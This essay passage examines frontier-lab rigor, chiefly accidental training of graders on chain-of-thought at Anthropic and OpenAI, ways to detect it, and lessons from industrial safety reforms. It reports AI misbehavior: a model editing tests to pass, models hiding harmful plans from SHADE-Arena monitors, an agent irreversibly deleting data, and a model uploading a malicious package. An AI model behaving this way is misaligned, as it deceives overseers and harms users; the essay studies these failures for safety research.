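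The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, or changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of all changes than before. Bug fixes followed AI-written changes no more often than new features did. Still, the number of reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4 because there were so many more changes, and the amount of cleanup work depends on the number of reverts, not their share.

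Fault detection may also have got worse. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can revert it, so a flat revert rate could mean that the code was as good as before, or that it was worse and fewer people were checking it. He and colleagues warn that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or later maintenance problems.

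Studies of open-source software give some reason to worry. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI closed without explicit review, and that people who did not own the code got approval faster than core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI research and development projects, which are closer to a lab's own work. In those projects, human reviewers looked at AI-written changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Humans also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code.

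*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) is more encouraging. Review of changes written by AI agents became more common over time. Projects that skipped some reviews also seemed to skip them selectively, since they left 69% of agents' test changes unreviewed but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

But these studies measure reviews, not errors. He and colleagues cite earlier work in which developers worked faster but produced lower-quality code. They also cite a controlled experiment in which AI-assisted code was no harder for later developers to maintain. AI can also raise the share of errors detected. Opus 4.7, for example, found a bug that several human reviewers had missed. AI most likely leads a company to make many more changes, and therefore more mistakes in total, without making each change much worse. A frontier lab could differ from the company He and colleagues studied,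 which they describe as an unusually favorable place to adopt AI.

### Whether cheap mistakes predict expensive ones

A defender of the labs could accept all of this and say that it has little to do with safety. A sensible firm tolerates mistakes that do little harm and are easy to undo. Delaying every change to a chatbot's tone for another month of tests could easily be worse than letting the chatbot flatter users for a few days, especially when the firm can restore the old version in about 24 hours, as OpenAI did. Like the firm in the simple model, a sensible lab spends more on preventing larger losses, so it can make many small mistakes and still be careful with a model that can hack.

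Labs do seem to divide their effort in this way. OpenAI admitted after the GPT-4o episode that it had reviewed general behavior less formally than the dangers it was already tracking. OpenAI also showed incorrect performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video, and Altman attributed the errors to tired people working late. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*, he said the written announcement and the system card were accurate. If so, OpenAI got the more important documents right on the same deadline.

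The same people, tools and deadlines serve both product work and safety work. The stray Thai characters in Claude's answers came from a server that Anthropic had misconfigured. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model got limited internet access through a misconfigured DNS service. Both were configuration errors, but only the second weakened a barrier meant to contain an AI. OpenAI's outage in November 2026 also took down its Moderations service, which developers use to screen for harmful content, because nearly everything the company runs depends on one login system.

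A firm also has to know in advance which mistakes will do little harm. OpenAI had treated flattery as a matter of personality, and it fully recognized only after the launch how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It could withdraw the update, but it could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. Even the commercial cost can be hard to foresee. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers canceled their subscriptions over the Claude Code problems, and that a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

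Mistakes will become harder to undo as agents take over more work. The Decoder mentions two reports that GPT-5.6 Sol irreversibly deleted data on its own. An OpenAI employee said he had never seen anything like it, but the company's system card describes a comparable case. It began when the model could not find three virtual machines a user had told it to delete.

The defense therefore works well for errors in tone and layout, but badly for errors involving configuration, access rights or anything an agent can delete. It doesn't work at all for slips such as the accidental training on chains of thought, because a lab cannot say that it chose to be careless in a task it considers critical to safety.

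## Training errors that came back after they were found

Labs generally try to keep a model's chain of thought away from anything that scores the model during training. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally exposed it to scoring, and Anthropic did so again after staff had found and disclosed an earlier case.

Suppose a model in training has to repair a program so that it passes some tests. The model writes that the bug is hard to find and that it will edit the tests instead, and then does so. A grader that sees only the finished work may miss this and give a high score, but anyone who reads the reasoning can still find the plan. A grader that also sees the reasoning will probably give a low score. The model can then score better by not cheating, or by cheating without writing it down, and the grader may not be able to tell the difference. After enough training of this kind, innocent-looking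 reasoning is no longer good evidence that the model behaved well.

The labs use this evidence. OpenAI counts chain-of-thought monitoring as one layer of its safety approach. After Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository in 2026, Anthropic noted that the model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear signs that it was on the real internet. Such statements help investigators only if training has not taught the model what to write.

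Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a test that suggests how much a monitor gains from reading a model's reasoning. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete both an ordinary task and a harmful one without a monitor detecting the harmful one. Opus 4.8 succeeded in just over 1% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in 12% when the monitor could not. Some of the gap may be due to the model planning more freely when its reasoning is private.

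### What happened at Anthropic

Alex Mallen collected the early cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. CoT stands for chain of thought.

The first case is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The systems that judged the model in training could see its reasoning. Mallen thinks this happened because Anthropic was unclear about whether avoiding it was a priority. If so, it was not really an engineering error, since staff can't be expected to enforce a rule the company hasn't settled on.

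By December 2025, Anthropic had added a paragraph to its report on Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Mallen cites its report of a technical error that exposed the model's reasoning to the training signal in under 0.01% of episodes (individual attempts at a task during reinforcement learning), mostly near the end of training.

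In April, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that a fault in some training environments, the task settings in which a model practices, had exposed the model's reasoning to the scoring code. This affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes. The faulty environments all involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same fault had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

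So Opus 4.6 had both faults. Anthropic reported the small one in February but did not find the other, which was hundreds of times larger, until it was developing Mythos Preview. Mallen argues that the first discovery should have led the company to rework its process, at least enough to stop this particular mistake. An obvious next step would have been to search for other places where scoring code could see the reasoning. If Anthropic did that, it missed the larger fault in the same model.

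Opus 4.7 came out soon after the April report. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi relayed Anthropic's finding that the same fault had affected 7.8% of the model's episodes. He also listed Opus 4.5 among the affected models, which would contradict what Anthropic wrote in December. Anthropic's April list does not include Opus 4.5, so he may have made a mistake.

For Opus 4.8, released in late May, Anthropic reported that "technical errors" had exposed roughly 0.1% of episodes.

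| Model | Episodes exposed | Does it test the fix for the large fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | About 8%, according to Redwood Research | No, Anthropic had not yet found the fault |
| Mythos Preview | About 8% | No, Anthropic found the fault while developing it |
| Opus 4.7 | 7.8% | Probably not |
| Opus 4.8 | About 0.1% | Yes, at least in part |

Not every model in the table counts as a new failure to learn. Anthropic discovered the fault after Sonnet 4.6, so it could not have fixed it in that model. It may also have done most of Opus 4.7's training before the discovery, which is why Zvi expected the exposure.

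Opus 4.8 is therefore the first real test. The exposed share fell by a factor of almost 80, but some reasoning still leaked. If Anthropic did some of the training before the repair, the remaining 0.1% could come from the old fault. Otherwise, either the repair was incomplete or someone had introduced a new fault. A new fault would mean that the company had fixed one bug without making it much harder to create another.

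### How easy the large fault was to catch

Mallen suggests a simple check, which is to read exactly what the scoring code received in 100 random episodes. If a fault affects 8% of episodes, the chance that all 100 look fine is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000.

The same check would almost certainly have missed the smaller fault in Opus 4.6. Even if 0.01% of episodes had been faulty, the chance of missing it in a sample of 100 would have been 0.9999^100, or about 99%.

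| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples miss the fault | Samples needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 8%, as in Mythos Preview | 0.02% | 36 |
| 0.1%, as in Opus 4.8 | 90% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01%, just above the smaller fault in Opus 4.6 | 99% | About 30,000 |

These figures assume that the reader recognizes every exposed episode, which Mallen states as a condition. To do that, the reader has to know that the reasoning should not be there. Someone checking only whether the scores looked sensible might miss it. If such a reader noticed one exposed episode in ten, the chance of missing the large fault would rise from 0.02% to about 45%.

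The sample also has to resemble the real training. Mallen notes that before the first full run, a lab may not have a representative set of its environments and could easily leave out the office tasks. This is a fair excuse for missing the fault before training Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, but a weaker one for Mythos Preview, because by then the lab had records from earlier models to sample.

For small faults, Mallen recommends checking the most influential parts of training most closely, such as the end. If the 0.01% of episodes that are faulty all fell within the last 1% of training, they would make up 1% of the episodes there, and checking 100 episodes from that part would catch the fault about 63% of the time.

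A lab can also automate the search. Mallen's method is to take an episode, change only the reasoning, and score it again. If the score changes by more than it normally varies, the scoring code must be using the reasoning. A computer can do this for far more episodes than a person could read. The method could still miss a grader that reacts only to something rare, such as a model admitting it wants power, unless the altered reasoning happens to include such an admission.

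One reader of the forum copy of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* called this kind of error a solved problem, because an automated test could check that no reasoning reaches the scoring code before a change goes live. The reader guessed that the safety staff and the engineers who run the systems had not talked to each other.

Mallen similarly guesses that many groups were building training environments in parallel, with nobody responsible for making sure that all of them hid the reasoning. He thinks it should have taken a few person-hours to notice the large fault in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of person-weeks to set up a process that would fairly reliably catch bad environments before training. He calls this part of his essay wild speculation, and an outsider can easily underestimate how long it takes to change a large and unfamiliar system. But even if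 his estimate for the process is ten times too low, the work would have taken one engineer about five months, which is very little for a frontier lab.

Anthropic already checked environments before training for tasks that a model could cheat at and for instructions that did not match the scoring. It reported that these checks caught numerous problems but let some bad environments through, and that it had not measured how well they worked. Either these checks did not cover exposed reasoning, or they did and missed it.

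### How much harm it did

Anthropic can reasonably say in its defense that its safety argument did not depend much on the chain of thought. In the April report, it wrote that it had little confidence in any frontier model to give a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. Redwood Research accepts this defense. Mallen concludes that protecting the reasoning was not a top priority for Anthropic, and he doesn't treat the errors as typical of its safety work. He thinks the company tries harder with the parts of its plan that matter more.

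The defense is mostly right, but Anthropic relied on the reasoning to some extent. It argued that Mythos Preview would struggle to carry out a complicated plan in secret, because the model needs to write out long chains of reasoning and does not seem able to reliably disguise them. Anthropic's internal monitor also reads the chain of thought. The fault could have weakened both the argument and the monitor.

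Whether it did so is less clear. In the comments on the forum copy, one reader argued that the exposure should have had no effect, because a computer could check the results of the affected tasks and the score didn't depend on what the model had been thinking. Another reader replied that graders often also apply general rules of good behavior, and would naturally mark a model down for writing that it planned to cheat.

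The April report partly supports the second reader. Anthropic disclosed that the systems with access to the reasoning sometimes included preference models, which score how good a response seems. The reasoning could well affect those scores. Anthropic did not know whether the exposure had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

Later tests do not settle the question either. In SHADE-Arena, Anthropic used a keyword search to measure how often each model mentioned the harmful task in its reasoning. Most versions of the test told the models that the monitor could read this reasoning. At the highest reasoning effort, Mythos Preview mentioned the task only about 21% of the time, compared with about 77% for Opus 4.7 and 93% for Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it about 99% of the time, although the large fault had affected both of them. If the fault by itself made models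 secretive, their rates should have been closer to Mythos Preview's.

Anthropic also measured how well models follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as never mentioning a certain word. A high score is worrying because a model that can control its reasoning can leave things out of it. Scores peaked with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and then fell. The fall had already begun with Opus 4.7, which had almost the same exposure as Mythos Preview, so the scores only partly fit the idea that the exposure did harm.

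Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the last appendix to Mallen's essay, doubts that the accidents were the main problem. He thinks Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because Claude does not sharply separate its reasoning from its answers and sometimes thinks out loud in the answer. Graders are supposed to judge answers, so training can shape Claude's reasoning indirectly even if the scoring code works as intended.

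Any damage may also last after the training error is fixed. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic traces this line back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Correcting the scoring code is quick, but models trained on the old transcripts may still keep such content out of their reasoning.

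### The same mistake at OpenAI

Mallen's essay praised OpenAI for apparently having avoided the mistake. OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the same mistake.

Most discussions of the Anthropic errors barely mention OpenAI, so its case is a useful comparison. The main outside assessment is Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. During some of the training of recent OpenAI models, AI graders could read the chain of thought. OpenAI found this after building an automatic detection system and running it over past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of episodes, so a random sample of 100 episodes would have missed the problem about 22% of the time.

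OpenAI then tested whether the exposure had done harm. It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measurable effect on the scores. A measure of how well a monitor could understand each model from its reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that this measure had not changed, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

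Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's reassuring conclusion and judged that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The other 20% comes from possible effects too small or too rare for OpenAI's tests to pick up.

The reviewer gives a hypothetical example in which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marks it down only in those episodes. That would be 0.1% of 1.5% of episodes, or 15 in a million. The average score would hardly move, and the model's reasoning about mathematics or code would stay as readable as before. But the model might learn to stop mentioning its desire for power, and OpenAI would lose the one sign that something was wrong. The reviewer puts the chance of roughly this kind of harm at about 3%.

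Frontier training runs are so large that even fifteen affected samples in a million could amount to more training than researchers have used in almost any study of how quickly reasoning becomes unreliable. OpenAI ran its own experiments, and all but one had more affected samples than any of the released models. The reviewer found these experiments convincing for the kinds of change OpenAI had looked for, such as a model sounding more confident in its reasoning, but the experiments did not test whether a model stops making rare admissions.

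The review also shows how much an outsider has to take on trust. The first draft of OpenAI's report left out facts the reviewer needed, and OpenAI added answers to the most important questions when asked. Even so, the reviewer wrote that the report would not convince anyone who suspected OpenAI of presenting evidence selectively.

OpenAI handled the discovery well. It searched its past runs without waiting for someone to find the problem by chance, measured the consequences, and let critics see the report before publication. If it keeps using the detector, it may have solved this particular problem. But it released several models before it knew they had the fault.

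### Whether care follows priority

Mallen's defense of Anthropic implies that a lab is more careful with whatever its safety argument depends on. If that is generally true, errors like these are less worrying than they look, because a lab will become more careful with the chain of thought once its safety argument depends on it.

Some of the evidence fits the idea that labs become more rigorous as the stakes become visible. Anthropic exposed Opus 4's reasoning before it had clearly decided whether this mattered. After April's embarrassment, it cut the exposure sharply and ran several tests on Opus 4.8 to look for damage. OpenAI treats monitoring its models' reasoning as one of its layers of defense and built a tool to protect it.

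Anthropic had already put its rule in writing when it missed the two faults in Opus 4.6. A company can sincerely want something without assigning anyone to check that it happens. OpenAI also made the mistake, although it said it relied on monitoring.

It is also too easy to explain any failure afterwards by saying that the task can't have been a high priority. A proper test of the idea would require knowing a lab's priorities in advance and then comparing its errors in important and unimportant work. The closest thing to such a comparison is in Anthropic's April report, and it does not favor the idea. Anthropic had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and its safety argument relied heavily on all four. It did not think the errors posed significant risks with Mythos Preview, but admitted they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable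 future models".

A lab's priorities can also change too late. Anthropic relied little on the chain of thought in April 2026, but a few months later it was using Mythos 5's reasoning to work out what the model had believed while attacking a real system. A lab that starts to need this evidence cannot retroactively protect the reasoning of models it has already trained, or of the earlier models they learned from. The couple of person-weeks of work that Mallen had in mind would have helped most before Opus 4.6, when Anthropic had less reason to do it.

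## How disasters changed practice in other industries

No frontier lab has yet had an accident that killed many people, so anyone who expects labs to reform after one has to argue from what other industries did. Barrell (1992) wrote in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that industry and government often notice the gaps in their rules only after a major accident. He ran offshore safety at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which took over that work because an oil platform had exploded.

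Some organizations became far more careful after a disaster. Others announced a program but changed little, and a few people acted before anything went wrong.

### The Navy after the loss of USS Thresher

USS Thresher, the first of a new class of American nuclear submarines, sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's best account of the cause. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. On her last visit to the shipyard, workers checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the understanding that the checks would not delay the ship, and found that 14% were substandard. If the other joints were as bad, more than 400 were substandard in total.

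The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water shorted the electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. Ice then probably blocked the pipes that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks. The shipyard had known that about one in seven of the tested joints was poor, but it let the submarine leave with some 2,850 joints untested.

The reaction to the sinking was much stronger. The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive, even though it was in an arms race with the Soviet Union. Two months later it set up a safety program called SUBSAFE, according to Naval Sea Systems Command, and in December 1963 it issued the criterion for certifying submarines.

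SUBSAFE covers only what keeps water out and what lets a flooded submarine surface. Workers sign records of what they did, and independent reviewers check them. A submarine cannot be certified without these records, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Before sea trials, the manager responsible for the submarine presents the evidence to a certifying official, with a technical expert and someone from the safety office present. Any of them can stop the process until a problem is resolved. Many designers and senior managers then go to sea on the trials, so they have a personal stake in the result.

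Sullivan reported that the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and only one since. At the old rate, it would have lost about thirteen in the next forty years. That comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because early submarines were primitive and only three of the sixteen losses came after the Second World War. But even at the postwar rate, the expected number of losses would be six or seven, and the chance of one or none would be about 1%.

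The exception was USS Scorpion, which had no SUBSAFE certificate when it sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. The Navy thinks the program would not have saved it. Still, even though the Navy had reacted within weeks, it had an uncertified submarine at sea five years later.

### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. Nobody died in the accident, but the cleanup took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion.

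The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, led by John Kemeny, found that a similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier. The operators there had made the same mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and no serious harm resulted. Engineers at the company that built both reactors had urged it to warn its other customers, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

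Within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect nuclear plants. James Ellis, who later headed INPO, said the accident had exposed weaknesses in standards, training, emergency response and the sharing of operating experience, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. By 2011, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Some of the inspectors work at other companies' plants, so they know where to look and bring what they learn back to their own plants.

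The standard history is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that one more serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power in America, so each had a selfish reason to care how the others ran their reactors. INPO grades every plant, and the chief executives hear their plants' grades in front of their peers.

The utilities' own mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when setting premiums, according to the US oil spill commission's 2011 report. This meets Shavell's condition that the insurer can see how careful the firm is, because INPO's inspectors know how to run a reactor.

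After the accident, which killed no one, the typical American reactor went from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 to about one in 1990, by the industry's count. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) imposed many new requirements in the same years, and a utility loses revenue whenever a reactor stops.

### The chemical industry after Bhopal

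In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies found that the public blamed all of them, and in 1989 their trade association started a program called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no required amount of improvement. Companies assessed their own progress, and by 2000 the association had never expelled one for falling short.

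King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, giving more weight to more toxic chemicals. They scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for a plant of its type and size that year. They then combined the scores by company and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

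Companies that polluted more than was typical for their type of business were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members' improvement sped up.

The finding that members did worse is uncertain. It disappeared in a second analysis that compared each company with itself over time, though this was a weak test because few companies joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. The study also measured routine pollution, not accidents like Bhopal. King and Lenox can say fairly confidently that they found no sign that the program made members cleaner.

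Their explanation is that membership could hide a company's poor record by letting it share the reputation of better companies, which made it harder for outsiders to tell them apart. They contrast this with INPO, which had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant. In one case, the NRC ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The nuclear industry also had fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition between them.

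By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced the old codes and added a security program with third-party checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs rely on outside pressure and impartial checks. He also cited a federal report that credited his study with helping to improve Responsible Care.

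After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing eleven people, the oil spill commission wanted oil companies to create something like the nuclear industry's INPO. Scientific American's *Safety First* points out that rigs vary more than reactors do and that the companies might need an exemption from antitrust law. The commission also distrusted the American Petroleum Institute, which already set the industry's standards, because it lobbied for the industry too.

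### The North Sea after Piper Alpha

Britain had already had one chance to reform offshore safety. *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* (Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, 2021) recounts that the country's first offshore rig, the Sea Gem, collapsed in 1965 and killed thirteen workers. Parliament passed a law in 1971, and officials wrote detailed rules under it. Companies learned to comply with the rules but had little reason to study the dangers of their own platforms. In 1980 a government committee considered who should regulate offshore safety and left the job with the Department of Energy instead of giving it to the Health and Safety Executive.

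The UK Department of Energy inspected the Piper Alpha platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988. On 6 July 1988, gas condensate leaked from a pump that workers had restarted after maintenance. The explosions and fire killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found a striking contrast between the inspectors' reports and the evidence he heard, according to Oil & Gas Journal (1990).

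Cullen made 106 recommendations in November 1990, and the government accepted them in full (Hansard, 1996). HSE became the regulator. Each operator had to write a safety case for each installation, showing that it had identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable. From 30 November 1995, more than seven years after the fire, it was illegal to run an installation without an accepted safety case. A BP safety manager quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* warned that failing to meet the requirements could shut down a company's operations, at enormous cost.

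The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reviewed companies' safety cases before accepting them. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (HSE, 1995) reports 13 problems that companies had to resolve before HSE would accept a safety case and another 575 that might have prevented acceptance. Some companies had to install new equipment or better fire protection on escape routes. By 1995, the industry had spent between £2.3 billion and £2.6 billion responding to the disaster, about half of it because of the safety case rules.

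HSE could compare the risk at thirteen installations before and after the planned work. The expected number of deaths fell 70%, from 4 a year to about 1.2. But the operators calculated these figures themselves, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement. HSE acknowledged that some of the work was done for other reasons, including commercial ones.

Acheampong and colleagues later studied actual leaks and found a significant fall in oil and gas releases between 1995 and 2011, after allowing for things like the age and type of installation. Energy Voice gives the average fall as 3.2% a year and attributes it to the safety case regime. At that rate, the total fall over the period would be about 40%. The raw count fell further, from more than 300 in 1994 to just over 100 in 2011, but 1994 was the peak, so starting there exaggerates the trend.

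The data begin after the new rules took effect, and the rules covered every installation, so nobody can tell what would have happened in the North Sea without them. Fewer leaks also don't guarantee safety. Around the thirtieth anniversary of Piper Alpha, HSE said that some operators had recently come "perilously close to disaster", according to the Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*.

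Safety cases have critics too. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation* argues that safety cases leave oil companies to do work that regulators should do. HSE's answer is that a company does more thorough work when it knows the regulator will probe it. That answer depends on a regulator who is able to probe, so it doesn't apply when a lab is the only judge of its own safety case.

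### American drug law after the elixir deaths

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting solvent. The company checked the product's flavor, smell and appearance but did not test whether it was poisonous, and no law required it to. The "elixir" killed more than 100 people that autumn, many of them children.

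The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tracked down most of the remaining bottles, but it could seize them only because the label was false. An elixir was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one did not. If the company had called the product a solution, the FDA could not have seized it. The company's owner said he did not feel that the company was responsible.

A bill to strengthen drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, Congress added a requirement that companies show that a new drug was safe before selling it. President Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938, about eight months after the poisonings.

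The US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The best evidence of its effect is the case of thalidomide. In 1960 a company applied to sell the drug in the United States, and Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better proof of safety. Before she got it, doctors in other countries linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. West Germany, where the drug had been on sale, had thousands of affected babies, while the United States recorded fewer than twenty.

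Kelsey deserves much of the credit for keeping thalidomide off the American market, because the 1938 law let a company start selling a drug after a short wait unless the FDA objected. The law also let the company seeking approval for thalidomide give samples to more than 1,000 doctors as an experiment. Congress closed both gaps in 1962, after thalidomide had made the dangers clear. Diethylene glycol continued to kill people in other countries, including more than 80 children in Haiti who took contaminated medicine in 1995 and 1996.

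### Two cases of acting beforehand

If industries changed only after disasters, nothing much should have happened to genetic engineering in the 1970s or to computers in the 1990s.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Nobody was known to have fallen ill from such work, but they worried about dangers such as bacteria carrying genes from tumor viruses. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules for the research it funded.

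The scientists competed hard for discoveries, but most of them worked at public institutions and had no product to launch. Berg later wrote that this had left them free to speak, which would be harder once many researchers worked for companies. The pause was also short, and safeguards were available, including weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Scientists who broke the rules could lose their grants.

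No known disaster followed Asilomar, but scientists soon decided that the danger was smaller than they had feared and relaxed the rules. The episode shows that people can act early, but not that doing so prevented a disaster.

The Y2K bug, one of Schubert's examples of a disaster that people worked to avoid, was a much bigger and more commercial case. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. American businesses and governments spent about $100 billion fixing this, by one official estimate. Very little went wrong on the day. Some countries that prepared much less also had few failures, so part of the money may have been wasted, though those countries may have benefited from software that suppliers elsewhere had already fixed.

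Everyone knew the deadline for fixing the Year 2000 computer bug, and no company could gain by reaching it first. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch it fail, which made the danger hard to dispute. Some small failures also came early. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued because its new cash registers crashed when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000. A company whose computers stopped would bear most of the loss itself, so managers had a business reason to pay for repairs. American regulators also gave banks deadlines and made listed companies report on their preparations.

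A frontier lab has few of these advantages. It doesn't know when a model will become too dangerous, it can gain by being first, and outsiders would bear much of the harm. Its tests are also less convincing than running a system with its clock set forward, because a model may detect that it is being tested.

### Why famous cases mislead

The two cases show that people sometimes act before a disaster, but not how often. Famous disasters don't show how often either, because people tend to remember them for the reforms that followed. An invented example shows how large the error from relying on famous disasters can be.

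| Invented industries | Total | Reformed | Famous reforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a disaster | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Saw the danger but had no disaster | 80 | 16 | 2 |

In this example, a disaster doubles the chance of reform from 20% to 40%. Working that out requires counting the cases without reform and the lesser-known reforms as well as the famous ones. Someone who studied only the ten famous reforms, eight of which followed a disaster, might conclude that industries rarely change without one, when 16 of the 24 reforms happened without a disaster. Looking only at the eight famous disasters would suggest that disasters always lead to reform, but 12 of the 20 did not.

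Successes at preventing accidents are hard to find because they don't lead to public inquiries. Failed reforms are easier to find, and the cases above include several. For example, Britain changed its law after the Sea Gem disaster and still had Piper Alpha. SUBSAFE, INPO, the safety case and the 1938 law are famous largely because they worked, so they show what reform can look like after a disaster but are weak evidence of how likely it is. All four also followed disasters that left people able to learn from them.

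### What a disaster adds

In each of these four cases, people already had much of what they needed to be careful.

| Disaster | What people already had | What came afterwards | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresher | Ultrasonic tests showing weak joints | SUBSAFE certification criterion | 8 months |
| Three Mile Island | A warning from Davis-Besse | INPO | 9 months |
| Piper Alpha | Safety reports, compulsory at hazardous onshore plants since 1984 | Compulsory offshore safety cases | 7 years and 5 months |
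| Elixir sulfanilamide | A stalled bill and simple toxicity tests on animals | Proof of safety before sale | About 8 months |

Reform was quick where the Navy could order it, where a small group of companies agreed to it, or where a bill had already been drafted. It took longer in the North Sea, where a judge had to investigate, the government had to write regulations, and companies then had to prepare a safety case for every installation. AI labs and governments could shorten a similar delay by drafting rules and training inspectors before they need them.

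In all four reforms, someone other than the people under pressure to deliver checks the work, and that person can either stop it or call on someone who can. Responsible Care, by contrast, let companies assess their own work. Under SUBSAFE and the safety case rules, a submarine cannot go on sea trials and a platform cannot operate until someone has accepted the evidence. American drug law did not require this kind of approval until 1962. INPO had no veto, but the NRC and the insurer backed it. The checks in all four reforms also continue after the first approval.

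Labs could adopt most of these features without waiting for a disaster. Next month, a lab could introduce signed records, independent reviewers and a safety office with a veto. This would cost money and cause some delay, and the lab could still abolish the veto whenever it became inconvenient.

A rule that binds competitors is harder to get, because no single company can impose one. In the drug and oil cases, the government imposed such rules only after people had died, although reformers had asked for a stronger drug law years before. Biologists got such rules after the Asilomar conference without any deaths, because one public agency funded much of the research. The utilities got theirs after an accident that killed nobody, but they mostly sold electricity to customers who could not switch suppliers, so they did not lose business to a rival when they shut down a plant for safety, as an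 AI lab might if it stopped for a month.

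## Why organizations relax again after a disaster

The Navy's SUBSAFE program and the nuclear industry's INPO have lasted for decades, but other organizations became careful after a disaster and then gradually relaxed. If AI labs do the same, a lab that tightened its checks after the incidents of 2026 could have loosened them by the time it trains a far more dangerous model.

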